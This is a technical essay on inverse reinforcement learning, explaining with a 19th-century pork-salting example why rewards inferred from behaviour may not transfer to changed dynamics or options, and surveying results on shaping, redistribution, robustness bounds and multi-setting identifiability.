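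### Potential shaping

The three families differ by a transformation that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, called potential shaping. Give each state $s$ an arbitrary credit $\Phi(s)$, pay the credit when the person enters the state and take it back when they leave:

$$R_{\text{shaped}}(s,a,s') = \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right] + R(s,a,s').$$

Along any course of events the payments cancel, apart from the credit of the state where everything began:

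$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Shaping changes the total reward of every course of events from the same starting point by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The cancellation doesn't depend on the dynamics, so as long as the discount stays the same, the shaped reward leads to the right behaviour in the old kitchen, the new one and any other. The shaping does no harm when a program uses the numbers to plan, but a person who reads them directly might wrongly conclude that the family loved having salted pork on the shelf and regretted eating it.

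That guarantee requires a reward written over the state, the action and the next state. The rewards in Cao and colleagues' formula depend only on the state and the action, so they can't pay different credits for different outcomes of the same act. They contain the average credit instead, and the average comes from the old dynamics:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s,a)\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

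When the dynamics change, the average is out of date and the added rewards no longer cancel. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify this as a reason rewards learned by IRL can fail in new surroundings.

The kitchen example shows the difference between the two forms. Suppose that, for the family that likes fresh pork, raw pork has a credit of 6, salted 6, fresh 10 and spoiled 0. Salting then earns $6 - 6 = 0$. Leaving the meat alone earns $10 - 6 = 4$ if it stays fresh and $0 - 6 = -6$ if it spoils. Eating earns nothing, because each meal's reward cancels against the credit taken back. In the old kitchen, leaving the meat alone earns $0.1 \times 4 - 0.9 \times 6 = -5$ on average. If the learner stores 4 and −6 separately, it can calculate the new average with a refrigerator, 3.5, and will correctly stop salting. If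 it stores only the −5, its stored rewards describe the family that likes salting for its own sake, and it will go on salting.

### Moving reward between outcomes

Keeping the outcomes separate brings in another ambiguity, and this one depends on the old dynamics however the learner writes the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call it $S'$-redistribution, where $S'$ stands for the next state. Two reward functions differ by $S'$-redistribution under dynamics $\tau$ if, for every state and action, they have the same expected reward, so that the differences between them average out to zero:

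$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\left[R_1(s,a,s') - R_2(s,a,s')\right] = 0.$$

A learner can therefore lower the reward for one possible outcome of an act and raise it for another, as long as the average stays the same. In the old kitchen, unsalted meat is worth 1 under any rewards for fresh and spoiled meat that satisfy $0.1 \times \text{fresh} + 0.9 \times \text{spoiled} = 1$. If salting is worth 6, all of these rewards predict the same behaviour.

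| Unsalted meat stays fresh | Unsalted meat spoils | Expected reward, old kitchen | Expected reward with a refrigerator | Best choice with a refrigerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 9.5 | Keep it fresh |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Salt it |
| −80 | 10 | 1.0 | −75.5 | Salt it |

Common sense is enough to rule out a family that loathes fresh pork and enjoys it rotten. It is harder to rule out a family that values fresh pork at 5.5 and spoiled pork at 0.5, perhaps because the dogs get it. That family also values unsalted meat at 1 in the old kitchen. With a refrigerator, it values unsalted meat at only 5.25, which is less than the value of salted meat, so it should go on salting. The recommendation switches from refrigerating unsalted meat to salting once spoiled pork is worth more than about 0.41. Because unsalted meat stayed fresh only one time in ten in the old kitchen, a small error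 about the value of spoiled meat forces an error nine times as large, in the opposite direction, about the value of fresh meat.

Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward function only up to potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution. The same holds for the demonstrator in Cao and colleagues' model. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that $S'$-redistribution appears only when rewards may depend on the next state. Earlier analyses missed it because Ng and Russell attached rewards to states, and Cao and colleagues attached them to states and actions.

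The ambiguity left by the family's behaviour doesn't affect which policy is better in the old kitchen. Skalse and Abate (2023) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and a positive change of scale. But Ng and Russell wanted to learn rewards because they considered a reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and redistribution undermines that transferability.

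How badly it does so is the subject of another theorem by Skalse and colleagues. Take any state and action whose dynamics have changed, and name any number. Some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives that action exactly that expected reward under the new dynamics. The proof needs only two equations. In the kitchen they are

$$0.1x + 0.9y = 1, \qquad 0.95x + 0.05y = L,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the rewards for fresh and spoiled meat and $L$ is the number someone named. Two different sets of probabilities always give equations that have a joint solution.

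The theorem holds however small the change in the dynamics, but the problem is often less serious than this suggests. If the chance of spoiling fell only from 0.90 to 0.89, unsalted meat could match salting's value of 6 only if the reward were 451 for fresh pork and −49 for spoiled pork. A learner given rough limits on rewards may ignore such solutions. With a refrigerator, though, reasonable limits hardly help. Even if both rewards lie between 0 and 10, unsalted meat could be worth anything from 0.06 to 9.5.

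### Rewards that depend only on the state

One approach is to exclude some reward functions in advance. Fu and colleagues allow only rewards that depend on the current state. Such a reward can't favour an act for its own sake, so unlike the last family in the first table, it can't encode "salting is good". They prove that if the person's true reward also depends only on the state, and the dynamics meet a condition, then a learner that finds a state-only reward explaining the behaviour has found the true one, up to a constant. They also prove a converse. If the true reward depends only on the state, then any learned reward that gives the right behaviour under all possible dynamics must too.

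Their method, adversarial IRL, trains two parts of a program against each other. One part learns to tell the demonstrations from the learner's own behaviour, and the other adjusts that behaviour until the first can't. The part that judges scores each step with

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

compared with how likely the learner was to take that step anyway. Here $g$ is the reward to keep. The terms with $h$ have the form of potential shaping, and they are there to absorb whatever belongs to the old dynamics, so that it stays out of $g$.

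Fu and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks. In small random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward. A version that let the reward also depend on actions did only slightly better than random behaviour when the dynamics changed. In a maze, the demonstrator had to go round a wall on the left, and the experimenters then moved the opening to the right. Only the state-only version of adversarial IRL reached the goal consistently, while the other methods headed for the old route. The hardest test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run before the experimenters shrank and disabled two of its legs. A copied policy scored −58.8, and a new policy trained on the learned state-only reward scored 130.3, because the ant turned round and crawled with its hind legs. This was still well short of the 315.5 from training on the true reward.

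The demonstrators were programs trained on a known reward, so the results don't show that people's wishes have this form. The restriction also lowered performance even when the setting stayed the same. On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted one.

### What the restriction assumes

The condition on the dynamics had to be corrected. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and they require a chain of links between all states. Cao and colleagues reply that this doesn't say enough about the person's actions. If only one action is available, all the states can still be linked, but watching someone who has no choice reveals nothing about what they want. In their corrected version, the links suffice if the outcome of every action is certain, or if each state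 offers at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states.

The old kitchen fails this test because its two actions lead to three outcomes. Even if rewards attach only to what the family eats, the behaviour shows only that salting the meat is worth 5 more than leaving it alone. Values of 10 for fresh meat and 0 for spoiled meat fit that difference, and so does a value of 1 for each. The restriction formally rules out redistribution, but here the same ambiguity remains as uncertainty about the value of each state.

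A single setting can reveal what people wanted if it offered them enough different risks. Suppose the house also has a cold cellar, where unsalted pork spoils only half the time. A family that values salted, fresh and spoiled pork at 6, 10 and 0 would salt about 73% of its pigs and put 27% in the cellar. If salted pork were still worth 6 but fresh and spoiled pork were both worth 1, the family would salt almost 99%. The odds between the three actions give the learner two equations for the two differences between the rewards, so it can recover all three rewards up to an additive constant.

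However, the learner recovers the family's wishes correctly only if the family doesn't mind how its meat gets to the table. Suppose the family values salted pork at 10 and fresh pork at 6, but dislikes the chore of salting, which it values at −4.4. A state-only learner can't represent the chore separately from the meat, so from the family's use of the cellar it would infer that salted pork is worth 5.6 and fresh pork 6. When a shop begins to sell pork ready salted, the learner will buy fresh, though the family would much rather have the salted. The old records would not reveal the error, because the family never had salted pork without doing the salting.

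Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a modeller can rewrite almost any task so that rewards depend only on states, by adding further states such as how tired the family was after a day of salting. But the learner may have no data on those states, and then restricting rewards to states becomes a claim about the person that "may or may not be warranted". The claim that people care only about results is substantial, because it leaves out effort and any duty or custom attached to an act.

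Skalse and colleagues recommend describing every answer that the data and the accepted assumptions allow, rather than adding assumptions until one answer remains, and then checking whether the remaining doubt affects the decision. In the kitchen example, suppose salting is worth 6. If spoiled pork was worth between 0 and 0.3 to the family, then unsalted meat in a refrigerator is worth between 6.95 and 9.5, and the learner can stop salting without knowing the exact figure. If spoiled pork might have been worth as much as 1, the range runs from 1.0 to 9.5, and the learner can't tell what to do. Knowing whether the family kept dogs would help the learner decide which assumption about spoiled pork is right, but the learner can't find that out by counting salted pigs.

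## How badly does a learner err if it assumes the wrong circumstances?

A learner's estimate of how often unsalted pork spoiled in the old kitchen will be somewhat off, and the learner may also be wrong about what else the family could have done with a pig. Keeping errors about the dynamics, such as the spoilage rate, small limits how much reward the learner can lose, but not how wrong it can be about what people wanted. An error about the options may be harmless, or it may lead the learner to conclude the opposite of the truth.

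### Reproducing the old results

Viano and colleagues study a learner that knows how much time the demonstrator spent in each state, but not which actions they took. The learner looks for a policy that spends the same share of time in each state under its own dynamics, and if several do, it picks the most random one. Suppose that, unlike in the earlier example, one in twenty of the family's salted pigs spoiled, while salted pork in today's kitchen always keeps. To reproduce the record, the learner must deliberately let one pig in twenty spoil.

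To measure how far apart two dynamics are, Viano and colleagues take the state and action for which they differ most and add up the differences in the probabilities of all the next states:

$$d(T_{\text{old}}, T_{\text{new}}) = \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \left| T_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s,a) - T_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s,a) \right|.$$

In the example, the chance of spoiling falls by 0.05 and the chance of keeping rises by 0.05, so the distance is 0.1. The largest possible distance is 2. Let $V_{\text{new}}$ be the value the learner would achieve if the demonstrations came from its own environment, and $V_{\text{old}}$ the value it achieves with demonstrations from the old one. If no reward is larger in size than $R_{\max}$, then

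$$\left| V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}} \right| \leq \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \, d(T_{\text{old}}, T_{\text{new}}).$$

This guarantee is weak. With a discount of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a distance of 0.1, the learner may lose up to 9 when the best achievable value is 10. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1, the distance must be about 0.011, so a historian would need to know the chance of spoiling to within about half a percentage point. With a discount of 0.99, the historian would need to know it to within about 0.05 percentage points to keep the loss below a tenth of the best value. These figures assume that the demonstrator never erred. If the demonstrator chose by an exponential rule, the proof adds a term that grows with the square root of the distance, and with two actions the limit rises from 9 to about 790.

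Viano and colleagues call their bound tight, but in the example they give to support this, the learner loses much less than the bound allows. The example has the same structure as the one with the spoiled pigs, except that the first result is permanent: the person gets 1 at every later step if it is good and −1 if it is bad. With the numbers above, the learner loses 0.9, a tenth of the bound of 9. The example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the distance, but not that it can reach the bound.

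In the proof, rewards depend only on the state, so a learner that spends the same time in each state as the demonstrator gets exactly the same reward. It misses any further reward that the new circumstances would have allowed. In a modern kitchen, such a learner would give the family its old standard of living, including the spoiled meat. If today's kitchen were worse than the old one, the learner might not achieve even that, because there might be no policy that reproduces the record.

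### Training against an opponent

To reduce the loss, Viano and colleagues train the learner in a game against an opponent that takes over a fixed share of its moves and makes the worst move available each time. The learner adjusts its policy until its own moves and the opponent's together reproduce the demonstrator's record. After training, the learner acts alone. If the opponent controls a share $1-\alpha$ of the moves, training this way approximates preparing for the worst dynamics within a distance of $2(1-\alpha)$ of the learner's own.

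With the spoiled pigs, an opponent that controls 5% of the moves spoils one pig in twenty by itself, so the learner can match the record only by salting every pig. Once the opponent is gone, the learner loses none. In the example with permanent results, the loss falls from 0.9 to zero, or to about 0.37 if the opponent controls only 3% of the moves. However, the general guarantee is worse for this learner than for the ordinary one, because the proof must also allow for the opponent's interference. With the same numbers, the limit on the loss rises from 9 to 19.

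The evidence that the method works more widely comes from simulations. Viano and colleagues used five gridworlds, small maps of squares on which a program moves one step at a time. Each move had some chance of ending on a random square, ranging from 0 to 20% for the demonstrator and from 0 to 10% for the learner. The more erratic the demonstrator's world was compared with the learner's, the worse the ordinary algorithm did, while the robust one stayed closer to the performance of a planner that knew the true reward. When the demonstrator's world was not very erratic, the robust learner sometimes did slightly worse than the ordinary one, because its precautions were unnecessary. The robust method also did better than the ordinary one on a map with continuous positions.

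The main comparison shows results for whichever opponent strength worked best, but a learner that doesn't know the true reward couldn't use those results to choose a strength. For practical use, Viano and colleagues recommend estimating the distance between the two dynamics and letting the opponent make a share of the moves equal to half that distance. This is reasonable for two cars that handle slightly differently. But the distance between a kitchen where unsalted pork spoils nine times in ten and one where it spoils one time in twenty is 1.7, so the opponent would make 85% of the moves, compared with 20% for the strongest opponent in the gridworld tests.

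### How a small error can reverse the inferred wish

A learner can limit its loss and still get people's wishes wrong. Skalse and Abate ask how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one. They remove the differences that can't affect the ranking of policies under given dynamics (potential shaping, $S'$-redistribution and scale), then take half the distance between what remains. The result is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, meaning the two have little to do with each other, but by their formula 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and exactly orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart. A reward function that ranks all policies equally is at distance 0.5 from any that doesn't.

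If the assumed dynamics differ from the real ones for even a single action, provably no guarantee below 0.5 is possible. This holds for demonstrators who never err, for Boltzmann-rational ones and for the entropy-maximising demonstrators in Cao and colleagues' model.

The idea of the proof fits into the kitchen. Suppose that unsalted pork spoiled with probability 0.90, but the learner assumes 0.89. Two families both value salted pork at 0 and disagree about everything else:

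| | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh pork | 90 | −90 |
| Spoiled pork | −10 | 10 |
| Unsalted pork on average, if 0.90 spoils | 0 | 0 |
| Unsalted pork on average, if 0.89 spoils | 1 | −1 |

In the old kitchen, neither family cares whether it salts its pork, so the two behave identically. In a kitchen where 89% of the pork spoils, they want opposite things, so the distance between them is 1. Because the learner sees the same behaviour from both families, it has to give the same answer for both, and that answer must be at least 0.5 away from at least one of them.

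A learner that knew the correct figure of 0.90 would have the same difficulty if it moved to the other kitchen, but it would rank the family's policies correctly for the old one. With the wrong dynamics, it may rank them wrongly even there. The theorem applies whether one judges the inferred wishes in the old setting, the assumed one or any other. In their longer analysis, Skalse and Abate prove that the learner can't be sure of finding even the best policy.

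In one example, a person on a slippery floor who tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right. Another might give −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one, which also averages 1. Both lead to the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes where the person intends, someone with the first reward function would step right and someone with the second would step left.

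Skalse and Abate prove the same result for the discount. Suppose a traveller can go straight home or stop at an inn on the way. Adding a reward of 90 for reaching the inn and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later makes no difference to someone with a discount of 0.9. With a discount of 0.95, the same change lowers the value of stopping by 5, and scaling up both numbers can lower it by as much as one likes. This is a difficulty for old records, since estimates of people's discounts vary widely even today.

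A wrong guess about how careful people were causes less error. In the Boltzmann-rational model, it only rescales the inferred rewards, so the ranking of policies in the old setting stays the same.

### Why both results can be true

Viano and colleagues' bound limits the consequences of a small error, whereas Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that a small error can lead the learner to infer the opposite of what someone wanted. This apparent conflict arises mostly because the two results measure consequences on different scales. Viano and colleagues measure the loss in units of reward and assume that rewards have a limited size. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores size and depends only on how the two reward functions rank the policies.

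Suppose the first family in the table has rewards that can't exceed 1. Its values then shrink to 1 for fresh pork and about −0.11 for spoiled pork. When 89% of the pork spoils, the family gains only about 0.011 per pig by not salting. A learner that mistakes it for the second family gets the family's wishes backwards, but loses almost nothing by acting on that mistake. With a refrigerator, where 5% of the pork spoils, the family would gain about 0.94 per pig by not salting, and a learner that made the same mistake would lose all of that. A mistake about what people want can therefore be nearly harmless in circumstances close to the old ones and become harmful as they change.

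The bound applies to a learner that reproduces the demonstrator's results, which it can do without understanding the demonstrator. A learner that plans afresh from the inferred wishes can do better than the old family did, but the bound doesn't limit how badly it does if it inferred those wishes wrongly.

The theorem describes a worst case, and one bad pair of reward functions is enough to prove it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner may avoid the problem if it considers only some reward functions, provided that the true one is among them. In the kitchen, the learner could rule out anyone who prefers spoiled pork to fresh, which removes the second family. Any remaining family that was indifferent in the old kitchen would either leave its pork unsalted at 0.89 or still be indifferent.

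The learner needn't be certain that the permitted reward functions include the true one. If they include it with 95% probability, and the learner always picks one of them, any guarantee that holds among them holds with at least 95% probability. There is also some evidence that typical errors are milder than the worst case. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

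### Wrong options

The shopper who bought expensive peanuts hadn't noticed the cheaper packet, so they had one option, while the robot assumed they had two. Freedman and colleagues call this mismatch choice set misspecification. They study cases where the person's choice is among the options the robot assumed, because otherwise the robot could tell that its assumptions were wrong and fall back on cautious behaviour.

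They sort these cases in two ways. The first is whether the robot's assumed set leaves out options the person had, adds options the person lacked, or does both. The second is whether the best option across both sets was available to the person (A) or only imagined by the robot (B). This gives five classes rather than six, because B is impossible when the robot adds no options.

| Class | Robot's assumed options | Was the best option open to the person? | Average regret |
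|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leave some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Add some | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leave some out and add others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Add some | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Leave some out and add others | No | 2.059 |

The averages come from simulations on four maps of 20 by 20 squares. A simulated person had to get from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner within 35 steps. The true reward combined a bonus for reaching the goal with penalties for crossing lava and for each step. The person picked the best path from the options they had, and the robot inferred the lava and step penalties twice, once using the person's real options and once using the wrong ones. Regret is how much better the robot did with the real options, so a negative figure means the mistake helped. Freedman and colleagues ran 24 cases in each class. The median regret was zero in every class, and the mistake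 usually changed the robot's beliefs without changing its route.

The figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other because, if the person would choose the same path from either set, swapping the robot's set with the person's changes the sign of the gain or loss from the mistake but not its size. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret in such cases is therefore exactly zero if each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. A robot that adds options as often as it leaves them out would then have no net gain or loss over many such cases.

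The theorem doesn't cover cases where the missing options would have changed the person's choice. In a fifth map, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests the place to stop. The robot assumed that they had also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The person hadn't, so they took a long path through some lava. The robot therefore misjudged what they minded, and its regret was 0.666.

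The worst errors are in B3, where one case had a regret of 24.7. In one example, the person had only two paths, both long and both through lava, and chose the slightly better one. The robot assumed that the worse path was unavailable and that the person could have taken shorter paths with less lava. The person's choice was the worst of these assumed options, so the robot concluded that the person liked lava and long walks.

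### Crediting the past with present options

A learner reading old records is likely to assume that people had the options of its own time. These errors don't cancel out, because a learner trained on modern data will often credit people in 1850 with a refrigerator and will rarely overlook a larder they did have. Whether this mistake does harm depends on what the family liked. If the family liked salted pork, it would have salted its meat even with a refrigerator, so the learner treats the salting as evidence of a taste the family really had, as in A2. If the family liked fresh pork, a refrigerator would have been its best option, and the error belongs to B2.

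If the learner wrongly adds a refrigerator to the old family's options, it becomes 97% sure that the family liked salt, just as it did in the first example when it assumed today's kitchen. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, robots that added options tended to be less certain than they should have been, but here the learner is too certain. Its regret is zero by their measure, because a learner with the right options would also salt the pork if it had to decide at once. But that measure leaves out the value of asking the family first.

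Records from the past also make B3 errors likely, because people forget the bad options that earlier generations avoided. Suppose a family in 1840 sent its ten-year-old to work in a mill because the family would otherwise have gone hungry. A learner that knows about schools but doesn't consider hunger assumes the child could have gone to school or played instead. The parents would have preferred either of those, but the learner thinks they rejected both, so it concludes that they wanted their child to work.

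Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. They drew most of their option sets at random, so the advice may not apply directly to historical records. For the mill family, adding hunger to the learner's list would turn a B3 error into a B2 error, which was about a ninth as harmful on average in the simulations. Adding more modern options, such as a scholarship, would only make the choice of the mill look stranger. The learner should add the options people had and rejected, but these are hard to find in records of what people did.

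The learner will not easily notice if it wrongly assumes that people had a modern option. If it had wrongly ruled an option out, any record of someone taking it would reveal the mistake, but a refrigerator that nobody could buy leaves the same record as one that nobody wanted. The best warning sign is that thousands of households with different tastes all seem to have turned down something attractive, in which case they probably never had the chance to accept it.

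## Does watching people in several different settings solve the problem?

A learner can find out more about the family's taste from one unusually cold winter than from any number of ordinary ones. In the old kitchen unsalted pork spoiled nine times in ten, so the family salted its meat whatever it liked. Suppose that in one hard winter the larder stays so cold that unsalted pork spoils with probability 0.2, and the family leaves its pig unsalted. Leaving the meat alone is now worth $0.8 \times 6 = 4.8$ to a family that likes salt and $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ to one that likes fresh, while salting is still worth 10 and 6. Under the same Boltzmann-rational rule as before,

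$$P(\text{unsalted} \mid \text{likes salt}) = \frac{e^{4.8}}{e^{4.8}+e^{10}} = 0.0055, \qquad P(\text{unsalted} \mid \text{likes fresh}) = \frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+e^{6}} = 0.881,$$

and a learner that began with even odds arrives at

$$P(\text{likes fresh} \mid \text{unsalted}) = \frac{0.881}{0.881+0.0055} \approx 0.99.$$

If the family had salted its pork despite the cold, the learner would have put the chance that the family likes salt at about 89%. Salting and not salting are both informative in the cold because a family that likes salt would behave differently from one that doesn't.

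With many pigs from each winter, the learner can recover the actual numbers. Write $S$, $F$ and $B$ for the values of salted, fresh and spoiled pork. The odds of salting show how much better salting was than not salting, which for the family that likes fresh meat is 5 in an ordinary winter and −2 in the cold one:

$$S - (0.1F + 0.9B) = 5, \qquad S - (0.8F + 0.2B) = -2.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $0.7(F - B) = 7$, so fresh pork is worth 10 more than spoiled pork, and salted pork is worth 6 more. We could not have worked out these differences from behaviour in an ordinary winter alone.

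$S$ still covers both the salted pork and the work of salting it, and a third winter wouldn't separate them however cold it was.

### Choosing the settings

Amin and Singh asked how fast a learner could work out someone's wishes if it could design the settings. They assumed that the person never errs and cares only about states. The learner starts by pairing up the states and letting the person either stay in one or move to the other. Each round of pairings halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst. The learner then has the person choose between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and changes the odds until it finds where the person's choice switches.

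For the family that likes fresh meat, the gamble would be a barrel of either fresh or spoiled pork, and the family should prefer salted pork once the chance of spoiled pork exceeds 0.4. Each answer halves the range of possible values for that threshold, so ten answers locate it to within about a thousandth. Because the learner can ask about all the states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the tolerated error.

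The family faces the same choice every winter, but the weather determines the odds. If the family never erred, its choices would show only that its switching point lies between 0.2 and 0.9. The equations above gave a more precise answer because they used how often the family departed from its usual choice, but that frequency is informative only if the assumed choice rule is right.

### Two settings that nobody designed

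Cao and colleagues proved that two settings are typically enough for a demonstrator who follows the exponential rule. A single setting leaves one free number for each state, the value $v(s)$ of being there. If the same reward function governs behaviour in an old and a new setting, the learner can write that reward in two ways and equate them:

$$\lambda \log \pi_1(a \mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T_1(s' \mid s,a)\,v_1(s') = \lambda \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + v_2(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T_2(s' \mid s,a)\,v_2(s').$$

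With the reward eliminated, $n$ states and $k$ actions give $nk$ equations, in which only the $2n$ values are unknown. If the dynamics differ in enough ways, the equations either fix the reward up to a constant or have no solution, in which case no single reward function explains both records. Observing two people who discount the future differently in the same surroundings can also be enough to fix the reward up to a constant.

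Cao and colleagues stated the condition on the dynamics in a form that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They put the coefficients of the unknown values into a matrix with one row for each state and action, and computed its rank, the number of linearly independent rows. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is $2n - 1$. The rank can't be $2n$, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour.

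A cut-down larder shows how this works. It has two states, good meat and spoiled meat, and each month the family either salts a new pig or leaves it unsalted. Salted meat always keeps, unsalted meat keeps with probability 0.1 in an ordinary winter and 0.8 in a cold one, and the discount is 0.9. (In this small model a taste for salt is part of the reward for salting.) The matrix, with the ordinary winter on the left and the cold one on the right, is

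$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 & 0 \\ -0.9 & 1 & -0.9 & 1 \\ 0.91 & -0.81 & 0.28 & -0.18 \\ -0.09 & 0.19 & -0.72 & 0.82 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top two rows are for salting the meat and the bottom two are for leaving it alone. The last row equals the second plus the third minus the first, so the rank is 3, which equals $2 \times 2 - 1$. The two winters therefore determine the reward. If the second winter had been as warm as the first, the right half would have repeated the left, the rank would have been 2, and the second set of records would have added no information.

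Most pairs of settings meet the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them had the full rank of 35. They also found full rank on a grid of 100 squares where 40% of one demonstrator's moves and 20% of the other's did not go as intended.

### How different the settings must be

Passing the test means only that unlimited data would settle the matter. Suppose the second winter was barely colder than the first, so that 89% of unsalted pork spoiled instead of 90%. The rank is still 3, but salting is now better by 4.9 instead of 5. To find $F - B$, the learner must divide that difference of 0.1 by the 0.01 change in spoilage, which multiplies any error in the difference by a hundred. With 10,000 pigs from each winter, chance variation alone would give the estimate a standard error of about 17, when the true value is 10. With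 the cold winter in place of the mild one, the standard error would be about 0.2.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the learner infers the opposite of what a person wants. The person prefers one of two states. In one setting their actions don't affect where they end up, and in another their actions affect it very slightly in one state. The rank condition holds, yet the opposite preference explains the behaviour in both settings almost perfectly, because someone with hardly any influence behaves much the same whatever they want. In a third setting, where actions do determine where the person goes, a learner with the reversed reward steers them away from the state they prefer.

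To measure how different two settings are, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare the changes to the reward that each setting fails to detect. These changes form a flat surface in the space of all reward functions, and two surfaces at a wide angle have little in common. Every setting fails to detect an added constant, so the smallest angle between the surfaces is always zero, and the one that matters is the next, $\theta_2$. If the learned reward explains both records to within an error $\hat\varepsilon$, the loss in any other setting is at most

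$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{C \sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $C$ depends on the problem. Halving a small angle makes the guaranteed limit about four times as large. The guarantee is also loose, because $1/C$ can grow exponentially with how far ahead the person looks. In simulations, though, the angle did predict success. One demonstrator crossed a grid in a north wind and another in an east wind, and as the wind grew stronger the learned reward worked better in a south wind, and also on a windless grid with the controls switched round.

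### Getting more from fewer demonstrations

Two lines of work from 2026 try to make better use of scarce demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses from a fixed list of settings. It tries each one in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the setting where another demonstration would add the most new information.

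In one test, the list held 100 random mazes, each with three goals of different value. A version of the method that skipped the initial round did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that worked through the list in order did with 100. The full method caught up with this version after about 60 demonstrations. Choosing settings carefully didn't help when all the settings on a list were equivalent.

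The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that it valued every reachable square equally. Records from periods when people had no good options could be similarly useful, because they show how people ranked the bad ones.

Historians can't create new conditions, such as a cold winter, but they can use the method by choosing which parish's account books to transcribe next. The method can't make up for gaps in the archive. Villin and colleagues split the possible loss in a new setting into two parts, one of which shrinks with more demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that no available setting reveals, so more demonstrations from the same settings don't reduce it.

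*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different case, in which the learner has demonstrations of good behaviour from an old setting but only records of what happened after each action in the new one. Estimating the reward from the old setting and then planning with it in the new one carries any error left over from fitting the old records into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both settings together, and prove that this leftover error then cancels to a first approximation, although errors about the old dynamics do not.

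They tested this on a simulator of patients with sepsis, with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations, and created the new setting by changing how patients responded. With 2,500 simulated patient histories from the old setting and 25,000 from the new, the joint method cut the mean squared error in the value of the patients' states from 83.4 to 6.7. The decisions improved much less, and their loss compared with the best policy fell from 0.171 to 0.168.

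This method requires researchers to decide beforehand which of several possible wishes is the true one. Hao and colleagues do this by fixing the reward for giving no treatment, and their experiment assumes that choice is correct. In the kitchen, a learner that set the rewards for leaving meat alone and for eating whatever resulted to zero would conclude that the family loves salting for its own sake, and would apply that conclusion in the new kitchen.

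### Wishes about things nobody could influence

Some wishes stay hidden however many settings the learner observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for what economists call exogenous variables, which follow their own course whatever anyone does. Weather is the obvious example. Let $w_t$ be the weather at time $t$, and suppose that the family gets an extra reward $g(w_t)$ from the weather itself. The total it expects is then

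$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t g(w_t)\right].$$

The family's actions affect only the first term. In any given climate, the second is the same for every policy, so it can't make one policy better than another. The weather may still affect what people do, as the cold winter did. A learner can find out whether people want fatter meat when it freezes, but not whether they like frost.

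This ambiguity does no harm as long as no one can control the weather. Rolland and colleagues simulated people crossing a grid in changeable wind. After four demonstrators, each with a different mix of winds, a fifth added no information. The learner had not recovered the true reward, but it could plan perfectly for any other mix of winds. In a standard model of a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates, the rank was 552, but full recovery required 799. Records from two levels of volatility were still enough to predict the firm's behaviour at a much higher level.

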